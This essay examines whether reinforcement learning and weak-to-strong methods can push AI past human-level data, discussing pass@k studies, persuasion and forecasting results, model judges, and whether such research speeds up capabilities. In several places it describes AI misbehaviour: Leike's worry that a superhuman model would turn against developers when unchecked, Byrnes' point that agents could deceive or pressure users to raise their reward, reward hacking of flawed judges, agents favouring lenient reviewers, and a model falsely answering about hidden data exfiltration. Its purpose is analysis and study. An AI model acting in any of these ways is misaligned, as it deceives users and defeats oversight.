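In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on checkable outcomes do much better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models solve more problems when both get 256 attempts. The pattern held across several benchmarks, model families and training algorithms. They concluded that the base models could already produce every line of reasoning the trained models used.

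The training loop helps explain this result. A model learns only from its own successful attempts, so the base model must already be able to produce them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without new solutions from outside, ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. As training makes one approach more likely, it makes others less likely, and some of those may have been the only way to solve harder problems.

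Other researchers have found that training can produce new solutions. The 2025 ProRL study trained a model for much longer than usual and reported that it solved problems its base model never did. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. The model began to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but as training went on, it lost the ability to solve others, which cancelled out more and more of this gain.

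The same study then restricted training to problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Pass@256 could fall when training used only problems the model already solved often. This suggests that an average can hide new abilities and that the choice of training problems matters a good deal.

The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on when it begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found sharpening when a model had first trained on correct solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. The researchers suggest that a model that has already seen the solutions mostly refines them, while a model that hasn't seen them must find its own. But it is much easier to exceed what the starting model can solve in 32 attempts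 than what it can solve in 256.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) tries to reconcile the conflicting findings. Its experiments show that a model's internal representation changes little during this kind of training, so the model keeps relying on features it learned earlier and improves mostly on easy problems. Training on hard problems can extend the range of problems it can solve, but it also makes the model forget how to solve some easier ones. Pass@k may therefore rise on unfamiliar tasks, where the model forgets little, while forgetting can hide the improvement on heavily trained tasks.

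In a small study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that training raised accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% on the first attempt, and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. They take the base model's 94.5% as proof that the knowledge was already there. That is a fair description of most problems, but sharpening existing knowledge would not by itself predict the further rise of 2.4 percentage points. Their better evidence comes from probes that detected reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity. The probes worked about equally well at all 13 points tested during training, so the model didn't seem to develop a clearer internal picture of mistakes.

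Outside information can extend a model's abilities more reliably. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used pass@k to find problems at or beyond a model's limit, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. Pass@256 rose above the base model's in three model families. But the new ideas came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that models can discover them from checked outcomes alone.

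### Why sharpening can still pass human level

Pass@256 can overstate or understate a model's ability. If a question has 1,000 possible answers, a program that guesses at random will get it right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time, so a base model can get credit for a problem it can't solve except by guessing. And a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will usually fail all 256. If it succeeds after further training, it may seem to have gained a new ability even though training only made it succeed more often.

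The distinction between learning a new ability and drawing out an existing one means little if the untrained model is allowed enough attempts. AlphaZero's network started with random weights and could not play Go in any practical sense. But it gave every legal move some probability, so an impractically long run of random games would have included one of champion standard. If that counted as already having the ability, AlphaZero would have learned nothing new from training.

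The same is true of long proofs. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. About one attempt in a million will succeed. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, 36% of attempts will succeed. This is sharpening, because the model has learned no new kind of step. But it can now produce a proof that it would almost never have found before. If no person had found that proof, sharpening has taken the model past human level on that problem.

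Yue and colleagues' result suggests that reinforcement learning builds heavily on pretraining, and so on what people wrote. It doesn't show that human data limits what models can do, because reinforcement learning can combine and select among those human ideas using a signal that doesn't depend on human judgement. A proof checker can also help after training, because a model can make thousands of attempts and keep only one that Lean accepts. A model that succeeds occasionally is then nearly as useful as one that succeeds every time, apart from the extra compute it needs.

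Developers therefore have a way past the human-data ceiling in mathematics that doesn't involve weak-to-strong methods. If a program can mark an answer correctly, there is little reason to train on a weaker supervisor's guesses about it. Weak labels might still save money where checking is slow or expensive, but they would add most to capabilities on tasks with no reliable check. Success in mathematics may not carry over to those tasks, and Understanding AI suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

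## Can any of this work where nobody can check the answer?

A proof checker can tell a valid proof from an invalid one, but no program can do the same for a business plan or a theory of justice. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sorts research by how people evaluate it. "Number-go-up" research is the easiest to evaluate, because success means improving one precise measurement, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In "normal science", researchers have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments can prove them wrong. He puts mathematics in this group because it has strong ways of checking an argument. The hardest to evaluate is "conceptual research", such as philosophy and futurism, where people evaluate a claim mainly by thinking and arguing about it.

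Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual by how people check it, not by how much imagination it takes. He doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions. A forecast of life in 2060 does count, because people need to judge it before anyone has the answer. He thinks people have a weak record of evaluating such work, given the widespread and persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics.

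Weak-to-strong methods have the most to offer where nobody can check the answer. When a task has a measurable score, developers can train on it directly, and scientists can at least run experiments to test their ideas. In conceptual research, human judgement is nearly the only signal, so there would be few alternatives to a method that turned flawed judgements into better ones.

But it would be hard to tell whether the method had worked. Suppose philosophers mark 1,000 arguments as sound or unsound, and a student model trained on their marks disagrees with them about 100. The student is a better judge than its supervisors if it is right about 80 of those, and a worse one if it is right about only 20. Burns and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they had held back the ground truth, but the philosophers have no ground truth to check against.

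In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike calls relying on the method when nobody can check the answer a "leap of faith on generalization", and says he is not a fan of it. Developers could sometimes pay for an extremely expensive check, but otherwise they would have to trust the method based on how well it had worked on other tasks. Leike adds that a superhuman model would probably recognise when its developers couldn't check its answers, and that this would be a natural time for it to turn against them.

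Some tasks seem harder to check than they are. Persuasion is an open-ended skill, for example, but experimenters can measure how much people change their minds.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, then had a text chat with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. Afterwards, participants rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

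The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each human group moved people beyond the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
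| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back after two sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Five to ten months after the political conversations, however, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

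The researchers do not report using weak labels or training the models for persuasion. They used ordinary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and prompted them to rely heavily on facts, a strategy that had been most effective in earlier experiments. The models' persuasiveness therefore came from their general training and from a prompt chosen partly on the basis of measured results.

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied the coached debaters. The AI's performance was superhuman on the measured task, but that doesn't show that the models found better arguments than people can make.

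It also doesn't show that they were right. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and how strongly participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false. Rewarding a model for changing minds would therefore do little to keep it accurate.

### Forecasting

Forecasting requires a similar kind of judgement about one-off events, but the answer eventually becomes known. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence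 now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth.

These comparisons favour AI in some ways. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. The Metaculus Cup doesn't necessarily attract the world's best forecasters, and it doesn't test predictions years ahead because its horizon is four months.

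The systems may also be copying human judgement. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets, where the price reflects the combined opinion of the people betting, and it shows entrants that price. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, calculated that by August none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the price, after correcting for the number of tests. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because on an early leaderboard 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on questions with no market price, which ForecastBench generates from sources such as economic statistics.

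### What trained the forecasters?

Most of the successful forecasting systems have used general-purpose models, as the persuasion study did. Mantic, a British startup, describes its approach in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Its system beat most of the professional forecasters in the Metaculus Cup in autumn 2025 without extra training of the underlying models.

Mantic then trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions. The events had happened after the model's training data ended, so Mantic knew the answers and the model didn't. The reward came from the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's true probability is *p* and the model forecasts *q*, the average penalty is

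$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by giving its honest estimate.

Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, the model gained only about 3 points. Turtel and colleagues found something similar in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where they trained a much smaller model, with 14 billion weights, on 110,000 events. It became about as accurate as o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and its stated probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than o1's did. Models can therefore learn forecasting from outcomes, although the best systems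 depend at least as much on the knowledge already in their general-purpose models.

The outcome of a single event can also be a poor label. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learned better when the target was the price in a busy prediction market than when it was the outcome. Suppose an event's true probability is 70% and the market price is 65%. The price is off by 5 points, while the outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, is off by 70 or 30. But over thousands of similar events, the outcomes average out to 70%, while the prices stay at 65%.

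Training on market prices is forecasting's closest equivalent to weak-to-strong training, because a crowd of people supplies the labels. A student trained this way could beat the crowd only if it didn't learn the crowd's shared errors. A student trained on outcomes could correct those errors, given enough events.

This advantage disappears on questions that never get an answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how cutting police budgets would change crime rates. A city can either cut its budget or leave it alone, so nobody sees the result of the other choice. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten interviewed expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Skill learned from measured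 outcomes may carry over to questions like these, but the Institute's test gives some reason to doubt it.

### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton want to train AI agents on measured results in areas far beyond forecasting. For example, a user might ask an assistant to improve their fitness, and a neural network would turn heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward. That network would then be adjusted based on the user's satisfaction, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning from measurements. The assistant could discover an exercise plan that no expert would have recommended beforehand.

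The measurements supply most of the signal, but someone still has to choose and combine them. A higher step count isn't the same as better health, and the agent will learn to exploit the difference if it can find it. The user can correct the reward only after noticing that something is wrong.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that a capable agent could also raise its reward by manipulating the user, for instance by deceiving or pressuring them into reporting satisfaction. More feedback doesn't solve this, because the agent can influence that feedback too. His objection is mainly about safety, but it also matters for capabilities, because once an agent can manipulate its reward, a rising reward no longer shows that it is getting better at the task.

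Slow results are a more ordinary difficulty. Carlsmith points out that a business strategy eventually makes money or doesn't, but such results are slow and scarce. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made more than five million attempts during training, whereas a company following a five-year plan gets one result in five years. Developers could train an agent in a simulation instead, but the agent would also learn the simulation's mistakes. Philosophy usually has no measurable results, even slow ones.

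Carlsmith suggests that developers might train models on tasks with precise scores until the resulting abilities carry over to other work. This would get past the human-data ceiling without weak-to-strong methods. There are small signs of such transfer. *OpenForecaster*, an account of training language models on past events, reports that forecasting practice also improved how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy on general-knowledge and science tests. But those tests have known answers, so they can't show whether the improvement extends to questions without known answers.

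### Rubrics and model judges

When there is no external score, developers have to construct one from somebody's judgement. This can succeed if good work is easier to recognise than to produce. Leike says he probably wouldn't have thought of weak-to-strong generalization himself, but he quickly saw that it was worth pursuing when Collin Burns proposed it. He also gives a rough measurement from OpenAI's early work on instruction following, where the gap between hired workers' ability to demonstrate answers and their ability to evaluate them was equivalent to about 100 to 1,000 times more pretraining compute.

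A rubric makes such evaluation easier by listing what a good answer should contain. A research plan might earn three points for a testable hypothesis, three for a proper control group and four for answering the main objection. A judge model marks each item, and the total becomes the reward. The signal comes from the people who wrote the rubric and the judge model's interpretation of it. Narrow questions are easier to mark consistently than "is this good research?", but the total leaves out anything the writers forgot, such as whether the hypothesis was worth testing.

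A small error in marking can grow during training. Suppose that nine in ten of the plans with full marks have a sound control group, and the tenth has one that only looks sound. If the judge model slightly prefers the faulty kind, each round of training might multiply the ratio of faulty to sound plans by 1.5. After ten rounds, the ratio would have gone from 1:9 to more than 6:1. The average reward would have risen throughout, so the developers couldn't detect the problem from the scores.

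Developers can also drop the rubric and ask a model which of two answers is better. The signal then comes from what the judge learned in training, much of it from human text and preferences. A judge and a student trained on similar data are likely to share some blind spots, and a panel of similar judges won't remove them.

Weak-to-strong methods could help by producing a better judge. Leike proposes using them to train a strong reward model on human labels, then using that model to train others. But Burns and colleagues' students gained least on predicting human preferences. Leike also noted that his team had not yet studied how robust such a reward model would be when another model was trained against it. A student could score well on a fixed set of answers and still be easy to exploit, because further training would push the other model toward answers that exploit the student's few remaining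 errors.

In another approach, called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how far this can go. He doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with AIs debating the relevant points. The persuasion study adds to the doubt, since its participants were poor at noticing false claims. But it didn't test debate directly, because the participants heard only one side, without an opponent who could have pointed out the falsehoods.

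### Research without a score

AI agents have been tried on AI research both with and without a score to raise. Anthropic's nine AI researchers raised their score dramatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied agents working without a score.

They gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. One paper was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

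The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request to rewrite the papers more clearly. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to those the researchers had first tried, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data from a model's internal activity and, when those failed, concluded that no such method could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

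Some kinds of question are harder than these, because here the agents could run experiments, which is close to what Carlsmith calls normal science. They still couldn't judge which experiments would settle the question or when to start again, and they had no score by which to see that they had gone wrong.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which makes the study a small test of model judges. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft without seeing how the agent had produced it, and never recommended acceptance. Many of its complaints matched those of the human experts, but it listed serious faults alongside minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and left the research unchanged. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. An agent that can choose among several judges can favour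 the most lenient one, even without training.

If a model can recognise faults in research that it fails to avoid in its own, it may have a latent ability that training could bring out. Kirgis and colleagues say that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning, but they can't establish that this reviewer was reliable. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A useful test would include papers that experts consider excellent.

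Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions their own way, knew that an AI had written them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared, so the failures are probably not specific to one model or one set of tools. Their result describes what agents could do in mid-2026 and doesn't establish a lasting limit, and they plan to test newer models.

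### Measuring a gain that nobody can see

Even if a student did learn better research judgement than its supervisors, PGR couldn't show it without correct answers.

Experts' judgments can serve as ground truth when the supervisors know less than the experts. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can recover them with the model's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. These experiments can show that a method takes people beyond their own ability, but only up to the experts' level.

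Beyond that point, expert labels can make a better student look worse. Suppose experts are right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, and one student copies them perfectly while another is right about 95%. If the second student's errors are independent of the experts', it agrees with them only 86% of the time:

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

If we score both models against the experts' answers, the one that copies the experts gets 100% and the more accurate student gets 86%. Better experts would reduce this problem, but only a source of answers independent of the experts can remove it.

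Later events can supply some of the missing answers. Researchers can train a model on information up to a certain date and ask it what happened next, so they don't have to wait for the answers. They have to make sure no later information reaches the model through its training data or its searches. They also need questions with clear answers, and those questions may be unlike the ones that matter most. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench includes questions like whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, while Good Judgment's clients ask about new political situations and emerging risks. Carlsmith also suggests simulating a whole society and asking a model to predict what happens in it. The simulation would provide answers to questions too hard for people to judge, though skill at predicting it might not transfer to real societies.

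Another approach is to extrapolate from easier tasks. If people can judge physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success makes it more likely that the same method works from level 2 to level 3, unless the model deliberately behaves differently when people can check its answers. But Kordi and colleagues found that gains from training on easy questions shrank as the test questions got harder, so success at level 2 is weak evidence of success at level 3.

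Having specialists occasionally check a model's answers would be more direct. If a team spends months investigating 100 answers and finds 85 correct, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large gain over human supervisors who score 60%, but not a small gain over experts who score 83%. Reducing the margin to about 2 points would take roughly 1,000 checks. On a truly conceptual question, the specialists might still disagree after months of work.

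Consistency checks work without knowing the answer. If a model gives a 60% chance that a law will pass and a 60% chance that it won't, the two forecasts are off by a total of at least 20 points. *OpenForecaster* applied checks like this to a model's predictions about events up to 2028. After training, one overall measure of contradictions fell by 15%, but contradictions between an event and its opposite rose by 46% on the same measure. Leike suggests combining many such checks, including whether a model's claims agree with those of a copy trained by weak-to-strong methods. He says a model that passed them all would be either telling the truth or "an incredibly consistent liar". It could also be honestly mistaken, since a false theory can be consistent.

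If the student can express the truth, the misfit theorem guarantees a gain that anyone can calculate from just the disagreement between student and supervisor. But on an unanswered question, nobody knows whether the student can express the truth. Finding out may take at least a few correct answers from outside, as in Li and Cai's example.

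## Does the argument show that weak-to-strong research speeds up capabilities?

Even if weak-to-strong methods removed the human-data ceiling, it wouldn't follow that research on them speeds up AI progress. A limit slows developers down only if they have reached it and have no other way past it. A method can also speed up progress without lifting any limit. Suppose a company needs $1 million of expert labels to bring a model to 80% on some task, and a new method gets the same model to 80% with $100,000 of poor labels. The company could already reach 80%, but now it can spend the other $900,000 on a larger model.

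### How the research could speed up AI

Weak-to-strong methods don't depend on what the labels are about. A procedure that uses unreliable labels to teach a model to recognise dangerous code might also teach it to recognise a promising drug. Burns and colleagues say one advantage of their approach is that success would be useful before superhuman models exist. They write that if GPT-4 needed only weak human supervision, it would be "more convenient to align models today". Aligning a model includes getting it to follow instructions, which is much of what customers pay for.

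Some researchers already use these methods to improve capabilities. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies weak-to-strong training to reward models that score steps in biological reasoning, and selects the most useful examples from data with many wrong labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite other work in which weak signals improved reasoning without expensive demonstrations. They add that such methods often need several teachers, repeated queries or complicated procedures, which would reduce the savings.

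Wen and colleagues write that a general weak-to-strong solution "would unlock bootstrapping" on problems whose results nobody can grade. For example, Anthropic suggests using better methods of this kind to train Claude to plan research projects. It says this matters because alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves problems that are hard to verify. If so, the methods would help alignment research more. But capabilities researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at this on ordinary machine-learning questions. A model with better research judgement would probably speed up both kinds of work.

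Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, argue that developers should deliberately improve capabilities and alignment together. They define competence as doing what the user asks and conformity as doing what a system ought to do. They propose training increasingly powerful models on increasingly hard tasks. In each round, developers train a model on correct labels if they have them, and otherwise on labels from the previous round. The developers then look for harmful behaviour in the more competent model, work out safe responses with help from people and earlier models, and train the model on those responses. The aim is to discover dangerous behaviour while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

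This plan improves competence before conformity in every round, so a careless developer could use the competence methods and skip the safety work. Kim and colleagues' paper offers a conceptual framework with some preliminary experiments, so it doesn't show how much faster capabilities would advance.

### Why the effect could be small

Kim and colleagues also distinguish a model's capacity (the knowledge and skills it has learned) from its capability (how well it performs). Capacity comes from pretraining, while capability depends mainly on later training. In these terms, a weak-to-strong method that works by elicitation raises capability but not capacity.

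Eliciting everything a model can already do would help its users, but that gain could happen only once. Suppose better pretraining raises the best models' potential performance by 10 points a year, and their actual performance is currently 10 points below it. Perfect elicitation would put actual performance a year ahead. After that, it would again rise by 10 points a year, unless the improved models made AI research faster.

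The gain might also shrink as models grow. Kim and colleagues report that larger models fitted deliberately flipped labels more readily than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied the errors of real weak supervisors less. The newer result, from Kim and colleagues, is a reason not to assume that larger models will always benefit more, though it doesn't overturn the older one because the experiments used different kinds of errors.

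Developers can also get past the ceiling in other ways, such as training on checkable outcomes in mathematics and code. Good labels are expensive, so commercial developers have good reason to learn from poor ones whether or not safety researchers study the problem. Burns and colleagues trace their methods to a long line of ordinary machine-learning research. Their confidence loss resembles a technique that Grandvalet and Bengio published in 2004, and training one model on another's labels was already common. Developers already knew about using imperfect labels before the 2023 paper, which drew attention to a much larger gap between supervisor and student.

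### What alignment needs from these methods

Burns and colleagues' main example, a million-line program, shows why alignment researchers want these methods. Tests can show that the program produces the right output, but people also need to know whether it is safe to run and whether the model answers questions about it honestly, meaning that it reports what it believes.

Suppose the program manages a company's payroll and passes every test, but in rare circumstances it copies employees' records to an outside server. Someone asks the model whether the program does this. If the human reviewers can't find the relevant lines, they will mark "no" as correct, and training on their labels will reward a false answer. If weak-to-strong generalization worked, the model would learn from the reviewers' correct labels on simpler programs to report what the code does, which would make it more honest but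 no better at programming.

This asymmetry is the best reply to the claim that the research mainly serves capabilities. Developers can train a model to write working code without relying on human judgement of that code, but they have no equally general test of whether the model is honest about it. Stopping weak-to-strong research could therefore slow safety more than capabilities. The reply holds only if the methods would produce honesty. A student that learns to say what its human reviewers believe would still give the wrong answer about the payroll program.

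Weak-to-strong generalization is an outcome of training. It becomes part of an alignment technique only when researchers specify what people will label, how the model will learn from the labels and why this should produce the behaviour they want. Demski says the method is most relevant where good feedback is missing, and that aligning a system with human values is clearly such a case. He adds that progress on weak-to-strong generalization wouldn't necessarily solve alignment. Only a version that always generalized correctly would do that, and it would also provide superintelligence.

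Demski himself is interested in learning from what he calls toy models. Nobody can write down everything people value, but health economists can calculate quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long people live with how healthy they are. A system trained on unlimited labels from this formula would eventually copy its flaws. Demski therefore proposes that each label should only shift the system's probabilities, and that the labels' total influence should be limited.

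Suppose the system gives odds of 1 to 4 that treatment A is better than treatment B. If each label favouring A doubles the odds, ten labels will raise them to 256 to 1. If instead the first label multiplies the odds by 2, the second by √2, the third by the square root of that, and so on, the labels together can never multiply them by more than 4, so the odds can approach 1 to 1 but not exceed it. Demski admits that the mathematical details are unfinished and says the idea gives no more hope of superhuman performance. Such research could help with alignment while adding little to capabilities.

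### The dispute over human feedback

Researchers have had a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argues that researchers needed a basic way to train models on human judgement before they could test harder ideas, such as debate, that use many of the same components.

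He also argues that the work did little to speed up AI. He thinks training on good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. Holding it back might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer, then make faster and more abrupt progress once they realised their mistake. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

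In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that a chatbot trained on good conversations would have had a similar effect, and that the public would soon have discovered how capable language models were. He estimated that ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both are rough guesses about the effect of the whole release, not just RLHF.

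The critic later cited Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that training on examples was not an adequate substitute for RLHF. Sydney had behaved so badly in public that the critic considered it commercially unviable. But the claim that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF was a guess, so the comparison couldn't settle the dispute.

How much weak-to-strong research speeds up capabilities depends on when someone else would have found the same methods. Suppose a new method lets developers reach some level of performance three months sooner than they would without it. If nobody else would have found the method, the research has saved three months. If a commercial team would have found it a month later, the research has saved at most one month. Learning from poor labels is an obvious commercial goal, so a short head start is more likely than a long one.

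Christiano says he is most convinced by the objection that most of the follow-up work to RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3. Researchers could have waited for better models and meanwhile studied methods that worked on smaller ones. Weak-to-strong research may have the same problem. If methods developed on small models don't transfer to large ones, early research will do little for either capabilities or alignment.

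RLHF also shows that a method developed for safety can become a standard part of commercial products. Christiano accepts that research to improve RLHF will keep making AI more useful, but he counts such research as alignment only if it addresses an important failure. He supports, for example, training models to give more correct answers where human overseers can't easily judge the results and no other feedback is available. Weak-to-strong research closely fits this description, and he tentatively considers such work beneficial on balance.

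### Do safety benchmarks measure capabilities?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace this kind of intuitive argument with measurement. By safetywashing they mean presenting an improvement in capabilities as progress on safety. They collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and combined them into one score for each model:

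$$\text{capabilities score}_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

$B_{ij}$ is model *i*'s result on test *j*, and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, sets the weights so that the combined score captures as much of the variation between models as possible. For the chat models, the score captured about 71%.

The team then compared each model's rank on this score with its rank on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe on that benchmark. They also compared the safety rankings with a ranking by training compute. The table shows some of the results.

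| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% | −31.6% |
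| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

QuALITY and GPQA, which researchers often use in scalable oversight experiments, turned out to be largely tests of general capability. The average correlation between ordinary capability tests was only 67.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that many scalable oversight methods relying on such datasets are repackaged ways of improving capabilities.

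Ren and colleagues also describe an argument that scalable oversight is "late-stage capabilities" research. The argument is that developers of very advanced systems will eventually need better feedback than ordinary people can give, so research on that feedback removes a future obstacle to capabilities. It could also apply to weak-to-strong methods. But Ren and colleagues list it among several intuitive arguments on both sides that they consider unreliable, and their measurements don't test it directly.

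The correlations show that more capable models score higher on GPQA, but not that a method tested on GPQA makes models more capable. For example, a debate procedure tested on GPQA might help a non-expert tell which of a model's science answers are right without increasing the model's knowledge of science.

Ren and colleagues write that the Brier score mostly reflects accuracy when used across different models, but can still be useful for comparing ways of improving calibration in a single model. Similarly, performance gap recovered (PGR) compares methods on a fixed pair of models, so a larger model doesn't automatically get a higher PGR. But when the task is answering science questions, a higher PGR means more correct answers, and it doesn't show that safety has improved. Weak-to-strong researchers could make a clearer case by testing their methods on behaviour such as sycophancy, which gets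 worse as models become more capable.

Anthropic has tried to separate the two in a different way. In a 2026 project, it had Claude Sonnet 5 devise alignment training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 proposed methods and training data instead of supplying weak labels. Within 60 hours, its best method, which used just over 2,000 training examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on safety tests. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. In the wider project, Anthropic rejected methods that made models less capable. This makes it less likely that the safety gains came at the expense of capabilities, but it doesn't rule out that capabilities also improved, because Anthropic tested only a limited set of them. More efficient alignment training could also help the company release models sooner.

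### What acceleration would look like

If weak-to-strong research were speeding up AI, developers should be using its methods to train leading models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes one public case, in which the company used what it calls iterative weak-to-strong alignment to train a model with 340 billion weights. It reports that the teacher model did not impose a ceiling on the student. Models generated over 98% of the alignment data, and people supplied only about 20,000 examples. NVIDIA relied on model-generated data because human data is slow and expensive to collect.

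This is good evidence that a developer found the approach useful, but weaker evidence that weak labels made the model more capable. NVIDIA had pretrained the base model on 9 trillion tokens. It also used that base model and 10,000 human preference examples to build a strong reward model, which filtered and ranked the generated data. The student therefore had more to learn from than a weak teacher's judgement. NVIDIA might also have used generated data even if there had been no research on weak-to-strong generalization, because human data is expensive.

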